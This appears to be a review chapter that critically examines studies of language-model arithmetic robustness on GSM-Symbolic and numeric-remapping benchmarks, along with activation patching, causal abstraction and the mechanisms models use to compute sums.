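The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The template term, a random intercept, gives each of the 100 stories its own level of difficulty, so 50 versions of one story don't count as 50 unrelated pieces of evidence. The coefficient b is then the effect of being a variant. To see how much b depends on the choice of stories, the researchers repeated the analysis 2,000 times, each time on a new sample of templates drawn from the 100.

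Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. After a correction for running 20 tests, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

The other models may still have been affected. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. For Phi-3 Medium, the odds of answering a variant correctly are an estimated 0.56 times the odds for an original, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.56. That range includes both a severe decline and a modest improvement, and a hundred originals are too few to tell these apart for a single model.

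### Larger numbers in the variants

The template for the problem about Sophie's toys raises another difficulty, because every variant has a larger total and a larger answer than the original. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, the template's program draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. The original total was 62 and the original answer was 14.

Długosz and colleagues found the same tendency across the benchmark. They compared all the whole numbers in the original questions with those in the variants, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic was 0.12, which means that for some value, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

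Number size is therefore a confounder. The variants are unfamiliar and also have larger numbers than the originals, and either difference could lower accuracy.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for this by counting the digits in answers and intermediate results. They found more three-digit results in the variants but no great increase overall. They also gave Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Medium isolated arithmetic questions such as "What is x plus y?" Both models were almost perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits, and very accurate at multiplication and division. But these were two of the stronger open models, and small error rates add up over several steps. A model that is right 98% of the time on a single operation will complete five in a row only about 90% of the time.

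To separate the two, Długosz and colleagues used each question's digit load, the sum of base-10 logarithms described earlier. For 12 and 13, it is

log 12 + log 13 = 1.08 + 1.11 = 2.19

For 120 and 1,300, it is

log 120 + log 1,300 = 2.08 + 3.11 = 5.19

The load has risen by exactly 3, one for each zero added, although 120 + 1,300 is hardly more difficult than 12 + 13.

They then added the digit load to the regression for the eight models with a significant drop. In the table below, an odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for an original of the same template.

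| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal digit load | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
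| Phi-3.5 Mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Larger numbers clearly reduced some models' accuracy. For phi-2, each additional digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. Changing (12, 13) to (120, 1,300) adds three digits, which would multiply the odds by 0.76³, or about 0.44.

Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for significance in half of the eight cases. This is correct but easy to misread, because the drops in these four models became uncertain but did not disappear. The estimate for Gemma 2B barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.49, and even Phi-3.5 Mini's odds ratio stayed well below 1. Of the four drops that remained significant, again only phi-2's would still be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

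### Other ways of writing the solution

Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the eight worked examples. One format used plainer wording, and another listed the given quantities and the target before the solution. In two others, the model wrote a short Python program and a computer ran it, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic.

Phi-2's behaviour is consistent with a weakness in calculation. Its accuracy still dropped on the variants in both new formats without code (by 8.0 and 17.0 points), but not in those with code, where it scored 3.6 points higher on the variants than on the originals in one format and 2.2 points lower in the other. The simpler code format raised its accuracy on the variants from 39.7% to 66.6%. The effect of digit load also disappeared. Phi-2 could evidently set up many of the problems that it had failed when it had to do the arithmetic itself.

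One such failure is Mistral 7B Instruct's answer to a variant of the toy problem with the numbers 71, 47 and 30 and a total of 238. The correct answer is 90 bouncy balls. The model added the three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from 158 to get −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. The failure came from subtracting in the wrong order, not from the mistake in addition.

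Five of the eight models had no significant drop in any of the four new formats. Długosz and colleagues interpret the drop for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral under the original format as reliance on learned patterns, though they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to formatting could also explain it. Llama 3 8B was very sensitive to formatting. It solved only 21% and 16% of the original problems under the two new formats without code, partly because it often returned nothing, so the lack of a significant drop there means little. Its score on the variants was 7.6 points lower than on the original problems in the original format, but 7.1 points higher in the simpler code format.

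All these models had 27 billion parameters or fewer and dated from 2024 or earlier. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. The model solved them by written reasoning, by writing one Python program, or by writing code in steps and seeing each result before continuing.

| Method | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) | Right only on the original | Right only on the variant |
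|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Running code did not improve robustness. This is compatible with the results for phi-2, because a program can only remove arithmetic errors, and Haiku 4.5 probably made few of those on school problems. Kutakh's test of the differences between the methods gave p = .096, which is too weak as evidence to rank them.

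That p-value does not test whether the drop itself is real. Written reasoning failed only on the variant in 18 pairs and only on the original in 5. If all pairs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs came from just 100 templates, and a single template can greatly affect the results. In one problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Both code methods failed on 9 of its 11 variants, while written reasoning failed on 2. That difference of 7 accounts for about half of the extra broken pairs the one-program method had compared with written reasoning, and for roughly all of the extra pairs that code in steps had.

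The official answers to another template are also doubtful. Pat is filling a 111-foot flower bed with flowers that are 12 inches wide and 1.5 feet apart. She already has 17, and more cost $6 each. The official answer is $342, but all three methods gave about $162 every time, and Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem. But each flower and its gap take up 2.5 feet, so about 44 fit, and Pat needs 27 more, which cost $162. The answer is $342 only if the flowers have no width.

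Kutakh notes that Haiku 4.5 may also have been trained on GSM-Symbolic, because the benchmark came out before the model's training data ended. Its small drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the tests with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It nevertheless concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models, although its evidence comes mainly from problems with added irrelevant clauses.

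Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) created GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K that extends to much larger numbers. According to Długosz and colleagues' summary, larger values often damaged the models' reasoning as well as their calculations, so passing the calculation to a program may not be enough. This complicates the correction for digit load, because if a large number leads a model to choose the wrong operation, a regression that controls for number size will remove that failure together with the ordinary calculation errors.

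### Problems selected because a model solved them

Writing templates by hand is slow. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the work with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. One of their examples is a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The procedure has five steps:

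1. GPT-OSS writes the solution as a formula, here *april + april / divisor*. A program checks that the original numbers, 48 and 2, give the official answer.
2. GPT-OSS lists which quantities may change and under what conditions, such as remaining whole numbers.
3. It proposes new values, here 30 and 5, and a program evaluates the formula to get the new answer, 36.
4. It lists the exact pieces of text to replace. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", and a number that the story mentions twice has to change in both places.
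5. A program makes the replacements and checks that the new quantities appear and the old ones are gone.

A final automatic audit discarded any question that still looked doubtful, leaving 732 from GSM8K, 1,597 from MAWPS and 570 from MultiArith. Barker and colleagues report that accuracy on the GSM8K questions fell by 12.16 points for GPT-OSS 120B, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 25.82 for Gemma4 31B. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular, no model's accuracy fell by more than 3.38 points.

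Barker and colleagues changed only problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and they calculated these figures as each model's drop from 100%, not from its measured score on the original problems. A model with a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem would solve about 900 of 1,000 problems. If a researcher kept those 900 and changed their numbers, the model would solve about 810 of the new versions, or 90%. By this method, its accuracy would have fallen by 10 points, even though changing the numbers had no effect. The drop appears because the selection excludes problems the model failed by chance the first time, but the model can still fail by chance on the new versions.

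The 100% baseline for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from GPT-OSS, which had solved the original questions. The next table instead gives each model's measured accuracy on all the originals, followed by its accuracy on the changed questions.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.35 → 74.18 | 94.47 → 98.25 | 97.83 → 98.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95 → 80.60 | 88.43 → 96.62 | 95.67 → 98.25 |
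| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.25 → 87.84 | 95.94 → 98.81 | 98.83 → 100.00 |

On MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models scored slightly higher on the changed questions than on the originals, presumably because the selection removed difficult and faulty problems. The "drops" for these two datasets are therefore increases.

On GSM8K the scores did fall, but the sets of questions differ, so we can only calculate an upper limit on the effect from the table. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 originals and Gemma4 solved 1,627. Even if those 1,885 included every problem Gemma4 solved, Gemma4's score on them would be only 86.3%. If the 732 retained problems were about as hard for Gemma4 as the rest, its drop would be at most 12.1 points instead of 25.82. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of at most 7.4 points instead of 19.40.

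GPT-OSS is the most informative case because the selection used its own answers. If it had the same 94.25% chance of solving every problem, selection alone would lower its score by 5.75 points. If its chances varied between problems, the drop would be smaller, because selection would favour problems it nearly always solves. Selection therefore explains at most about half of the 12.16-point drop, again assuming that the retained problems were typical. The remaining drop of at least 6.4 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 732.

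The new numbers may have caused that remainder, but Barker and colleagues' controls do not establish this. The most direct control would be to ask each model the unchanged versions of the same 732 questions again, and they report no such run. The conditions of the two runs also seem to have differed. Although 95% of the original MultiArith problems had a changed version in the test, all three models took about five times as long per question on the originals as on the changed ones, and new numbers alone are unlikely to explain that difference.

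The audit of the answers is careful but automatic. Its main safeguard is that the formula must reproduce the original answer, but a wrong formula can sometimes do so. In a problem with the numbers 2 and 2, for example, addition and multiplication both give 4, so the mistake appears only after the numbers change. About 47 faulty questions among the 732 would explain the remaining 6.4 points. A useful check would be to look at the 89 questions that GPT-OSS missed and see how often the other two models gave the same "wrong" answer, as people did by hand for SVAMP. Barker and colleagues call for more manual auditing, and warn that some apparent failures may be long answers that were cut off or that their software could not read.

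Models may also have memorized some of the original problems. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems, so at least 681 of the 2,000 originals must have come from the training set. A model that had learned those solutions would do better on the originals for that reason alone.

### What a drop can show

A drop that remains after these checks shows that a model's score on the original questions overstates how well it will do on new ones of the same kind. Whatever caused the drop, this matters to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark score. The drop does not show whether the model memorised the original questions, miscalculated with larger numbers or relied on a shortcut, and it falls even further short of showing that the model cannot reason.

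Better experiments can narrow down the cause of a change in accuracy. Using new numbers with the same digit counts and a similar number of carries would largely remove the effect of calculation difficulty. Asking the unchanged questions again would show the effect of selection, and letting a program do the arithmetic would separate calculation errors from errors in setting up the problem. Adding original problems would help more than adding variants of the same ones.

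Stable accuracy doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Changing only the numbers cannot expose a shortcut based on words, because the wording stays the same. The solver who adds whenever "more" appears, and so answers 17 to the problem about Tom's and Ann's apples, will answer 38 if 12 and 5 become 30 and 8. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change.

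## Intervening inside the network, and how such tests can mislead

Rewriting a problem shows which parts of the text affect a model's answer, but not how the model computes that answer. It also does not allow researchers to set the correct result separately, which limited Stolfo and colleagues' measurements. Hidden states are easier to control, because anyone who runs an open model can read them, overwrite them and let the remaining layers continue from the new values. Such experiments can test a specific claim about how a model calculates, but they can also appear to confirm a false one.

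### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity from hidden states. For numbers, it is often a linear regression, which multiplies each value in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines correlated numerical attributes, such as people's years of birth and death. Even an accurate probe for one of these attributes may partly be measuring the other.

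The bigger limitation is that a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it. In the problem where Tom has 5 more apples than Ann, the word "more" probably leaves a trace in later hidden states whether the model subtracts correctly or adds because of the word, so a probe could detect it equally well in both cases. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studies another way of finding features in hidden states, concludes that closing this gap "requires an intervention, not another measurement of the same representation".

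### One patch, step by step

The usual intervention is activation patching. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied it to GPT-NeoX-20B, using pairs of sums such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93. One patch takes four steps:

1. Base run: the model reads "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", and the researcher records the probabilities of 140, the correct answer, and 171.
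2. Source run: the model reads "Please calculate 78 + 93 =", whose answer is 171, and the researcher saves its internal values.
3. Replacement: the model reads the base problem again, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites its values with those from the source run.
4. Continued run: the later layers work with the altered values, and the researcher records the two probabilities again.

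Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token. Because the two prompts differ only in the second operand, a shift towards 171 suggests that the replaced values carried information about that operand and that later layers responded to it. They also changed the operator by using 78 − 62 as the source, and this patch reduced the probability of the correct sum by more than 30% at layer 14. The choice of source matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because a patch can detect only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. It would miss a component that makes the answer a number in both cases.

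Researchers often put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

The target here is the base run, which receives the patch. Each term is the log-probability of the source answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a certain answer and negative for any other. Suppose 171 has a log-probability of −0.1 in the source run, −4.1 in the target run and −1.1 after the patch. The effect is

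(−1.1 + 4.1) / (−0.1 + 4.1) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source run's log-probability, but values can fall outside this range. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), which uses a similar measure, reports an average of 1.38 for one group of prompts in StableLM-2 1.6B and interprets negative values as interference.

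In the invented example, a patch with an effect of 0.75 raises the probability of the source answer, 171, from 1.7% to 33%, not to 75%. The probability in the source run is 90%, so the effect would be only 0.36 if measured by probability. The choice of measure can change the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one prompt position in GPT-2 XL looked much more important when measured by probability than by the difference between two answers' scores.

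Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference in scores. The log-probability of 171 can rise either because a patch conveys 171 or because it makes every three-digit number more likely. Comparing 171 with 140 solves that problem, but a patch that merely damages the model may still increase the difference by lowering the score for 140, so they advise checking both answers separately. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also averages the differences over many prompts before dividing, so that a single prompt with a tiny denominator doesn't dominate the result.

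### Ablation and causal mediation

If a patch moves the answer to 171, the patched-in state was sufficient to do so in that context, but the model may not normally need it. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by switching it off, usually by setting its values to zero or to their average over many inputs. This is imprecise because it can remove everything a hidden state carries, including unrelated information such as the language of the prompt. A researcher can test more precisely by taking a problem the model solves and patching in values from a similar problem that lacks the property in question.

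The two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose a neuron produces the right sum only if two attention heads both supply an operand. Restoring one head in a failing run achieves nothing, while disabling either head in a working run breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one fixes the failing run, and disabling one does no harm to the working run. Real models can behave like this even when the second component is normally inactive, which is known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite experiments in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. A component that normally adds 2 points to the correct answer's score would then seem to add only 0.6.

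Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. A mediator is a factor through which part of an effect passes, like pregnancy in Pearl's pill example. In a language model, the hidden state mediates between the prompt and the answer. To measure the effect that passes through that state, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed but gives the state the value it would have under another prompt. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. Researchers have used these methods to trace how models add, and *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses them to study errors caused by distractors.

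### Testing for a whole algorithm

A patch can show that a state affects the output without identifying the calculation it belongs to. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, under which a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on both always give matching outputs.

For example, the algorithm taught in schools for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, carries 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, the tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the answer becomes 81. A network that implements this algorithm must hold the carry somewhere, and patching only the part that holds it from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should also produce 81.

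Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Two-digit numbers form 8,100 two-number addition problems, which give more than 65 million ordered pairs of base and source. Researchers therefore estimate the accuracy from a sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes.

Knowing which part to patch is harder, because a network rarely stores a quantity such as the carry in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between the runs and convert the result back. Most studies restrict the map to a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching anything.

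Distributed Alignment Search finds the rotation automatically. It patches many pairs, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and repeatedly adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which extends the method and applies it to Alpaca, this training maximises interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers then use the same score as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, so the search will look successful even if it finds a way to produce the right outputs when the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

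### A pathway that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. Given an input x, its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

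We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference between the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit, which carries the signal. But the patch changed the output by using the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

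They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model had to continue with "Mary". They used Distributed Alignment Search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. In one feed-forward layer, patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

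The method also worked in one case, where intervening on a direction in the hidden state after that layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After a comparable removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can also reject a genuine mechanism. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the signal, but after the same removal is applied to its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, an accuracy so low that they count it as a failure to find anything. Accuracy was around 85% in their own work on Alpaca.

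Their first objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the whole layer. Following their second would have prevented the mistake in practice, since a researcher who insisted on high accuracy would have discarded the direction. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, and that three effects of this size would together change the answer.

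### Parasite features

High accuracy is not a sufficient safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a learned map can join a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the outputs. They call the result a parasite feature. In a thought experiment, they give a language model an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. Yet a map that joins this neuron to the direction controlling singular and plural verbs can make the model continue "the man" with "is" and "the woman" with "are", as if the model normally used gender to choose the verb.

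The same can happen with the carry. A linear map that swaps one coordinate changes the hidden state as follows:

patched state = base state + (source reading − base reading) × write direction

The reading is the value of the swapped coordinate, and the write direction is where the map puts the difference. Suppose the reading is +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one. Suppose also that moving the state more than one unit up some other direction adds ten to the answer, and that moving it more than one unit down subtracts ten. If the map writes along that other direction, the patches work out like this:

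| Base | Source | Change in reading | Patched answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 18 + 11 (no carry) | −2 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 = 29 | 27 + 64 (carry) | +2 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 38 + 45 (carry) | 0 | 91 |

Every answer agrees with the school algorithm, even if the network never uses this reading to compute a tens digit. The same error could produce false evidence of a shortcut. If a map linked the trace of the word "more" to a direction that raises the answer, the model would appear to add because of that word.

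Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three assumptions:

- Some direction steers the output, so that moving the state far enough along it one way or the other produces the two answers in question.
- Some direction separates inputs that have the feature from inputs that lack it.
- The two groups are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, that a swap between groups changes the output while a swap within a group does not.

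The two directions must also differ. The theorem applies even if the network does not connect them. Sutter and colleagues expect its conditions to be met often.

They trained a map for the carry on 34,400 pairs of sums in Llama 3.1 8B, and it also worked on 1,000 held-out pairs. To test whether the model's addition depended on the two dimensions the map identified, they removed those dimensions from the hidden state at layer 20. Addition accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead gave an accuracy of 99.12% ± 0.13 across ten trials.

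If that ± 0.13 is a standard deviation, 98.8% is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random average, so the removal may have done slight harm. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a model that always added as if there were no carry would get about 45% of the sums wrong. The two dimensions were therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for addition. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage.

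In a further test, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition would do this, yet every map was at least 96.6% accurate. The search would evidently have found a carry mechanism whether or not the model had one. The original result is therefore no evidence for the school algorithm, though Llama could still have a carry in a form that linear maps miss.

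The map in these experiments was more flexible than the usual rotation because it could also stretch two of the rotated coordinates. A rotation has to write along the same direction it reads from and can't amplify the difference. Searches using only rotations had found no carry in Llama 3.1 8B, so the standard method would not have produced this false result.

Rotations can have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for them under stricter conditions, which require the two groups of inputs to lie further apart. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation linked the subject's gender to the verb about as well as the more flexible map did. At their best layers, the two maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13 and 12.

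### Checks on a causal claim

A claim that a model uses some internal feature needs evidence that the feature is both sufficient and necessary for the behavior. The effect of removing the feature is hard to interpret without an expected size to compare it with. For a carry feature, for example, the comparison could be the 45% of sums that depend on a carry. If removing the feature has almost no effect, the claim is doubtful, but it could still be true because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss (self-repair).

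Random controls show how much an intervention achieves by disturbing the network or by searching hard enough. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lists several for ordinary patches. One is to patch a run with its own values, which should change nothing, and another is to use values from an unrelated problem. If those values work as well as values from the matching problem, the effect doesn't depend on the matching problem's content. Learned maps need tougher controls, such as a network with random weights or an absurd target like adding 3 for every carry.

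An intervention should also change only the property it targets. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a test in Llama 3.1 8B in which a patch has to change the language the model associates with a city but not the city's continent or time zone. Similarly, an intervention on the carry should leave the ones digit unchanged.

Finally, researchers should train a map on many examples and test it on different ones. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for an additional experiment that fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, because such a direction may just return the source's answer. Testing on held-out inputs guards against this, but not against parasite features. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B to make a short review's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the review positive or negative. When they tested the map on nouns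 and adjectives absent from training, it still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other.

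## How language models compute sums internally

A model that answers "36 + 59 =" without generating intermediate steps has to do the addition within its layers. Researchers have used patching and ablation to study how models do this, mostly in open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The methods they found look little like school arithmetic, and researchers still disagree about how orderly those methods are.

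### Where the result appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave an early account of this process in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, mainly studying GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They copied the output of each attention and feed-forward layer from one question, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", into the same question with different numbers. This had large effects in three places: the first feed-forward layer at the operands, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the feed-forward layers around layer 20, also at the last token.

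A repeat of the experiment used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to distinguish components that carry the operands from those that carry the result. Only components that carry the operands should still have an effect on these pairs. In GPT-J, the later feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total feed-forward effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the result changed, but only 4.4% when it stayed the same. The share fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic. When GPT-J only had to copy a number from the question, the share was 8.7%.

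Attention apparently brings the operands and the operator to the end of the question, and later feed-forward layers turn them into a result. Newer studies largely support this account, but it doesn't explain how the layers add 25 and 7 to get 32.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons to find out how language models do arithmetic. They studied Llama3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" in which every number is a single token.

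They first searched for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task without the rest. Using 100 problems per operator that the model had solved, they patched each attention head and feed-forward layer in turn. In Llama3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication took twenty. Three of the heads worked for all four operators, and each copied either the first operand, the operator or the second operand to the last token.

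The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic problems. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with every component replaced this way and 1 is the full model. They describe this as 96% of the model's performance, which differs from accuracy because the scale is based on the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. If the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly.

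Within the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for good performance. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and recognised several kinds of rule:

- Operand range: the neuron responds when, for example, the first operand is between 0 and 100.
- Result range: one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those answers.
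- Remainder: one neuron responds when the operands leave a remainder of 2 on division by 5.
- Digit pattern: the neuron responds when, for example, the result has a 5 in the tens place.
- Special cases: some neurons respond to equal operands, and in subtraction they raise the score of 0. Some division neurons favour a few unrelated results.

A program assigned 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule. It matched a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly fitted the rule. This standard is fairly loose for the broadest rules, since "the first operand is at most 100" covers about a third of all the problems.

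The ablation tests are better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons associated with a given rule, then tested the model on problems the rule covers and problems it does not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the covered problems, and generally fell less on the others. The model could still solve many covered problems, presumably because other rules also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

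They also followed Pythia 6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their rule to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the heuristics did not replace some other method during this period. An earlier method could have disappeared before step 23,000, though, and Pythia is a poor calculator, as its accuracy on the four operations shows:

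| Model | + (%) | − (%) | × (%) | ÷ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3 70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The weaker models' high scores on division are misleading. The test counted only the whole-number part of each quotient, so the answer to half of the division problems was 0. A model that always answered 0 would score about 50%, and this would be a shortcut in the strict sense because it doesn't use the operands.

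### One sum, two partial answers

Rules this crude can still produce an exact answer. For 36 + 59, suppose one rule places the sum in the range from 88 to 97, and another gives the last digit as 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The sum must then be 95, since any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

The range must be narrow enough to contain only one number with the correct last digit. For 36 + 59, a rule that used only the tens digits would place the sum between 80 and 98, which includes both 85 and 95. A remainder rule could decide between them. When divided by 3, 36 has a remainder of 0 and 59 has a remainder of 2, so their sum must have a remainder of 2. The remainder is 2 for 95 but 1 for 85.

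In a network, such rules raise the scores of the numbers they allow but do not strictly exclude the others. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 200, and the range rule and the last-digit rule each add 5 points to every number they allow. Then 95 has 10 points, 28 other numbers have 5, and the rest have 0. Softmax gives 95 a probability of 84%. If each rule adds only 2 points, 95 is still the most probable answer, but its probability falls to 13%, and a stray signal that added slightly more than 2 points to 85's score would make the model answer 85.

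Llama3 8B may get some arithmetic problems wrong because its heuristic neurons together give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model had solved with 50 it had failed. The failed problems had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a lack of heuristics was not the cause. Those neurons gave the correct answer less total support than the neurons in the solved problems, but the difference was small and probably leaves many of the errors unexplained.

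Anthropic's researchers found the same two kinds of partial answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using this sum. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replaces the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces how its features activate one another. One path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. A parallel path combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

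The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The answer, 1995, is 36 + 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned something more general than a response to the text "36 + 59".

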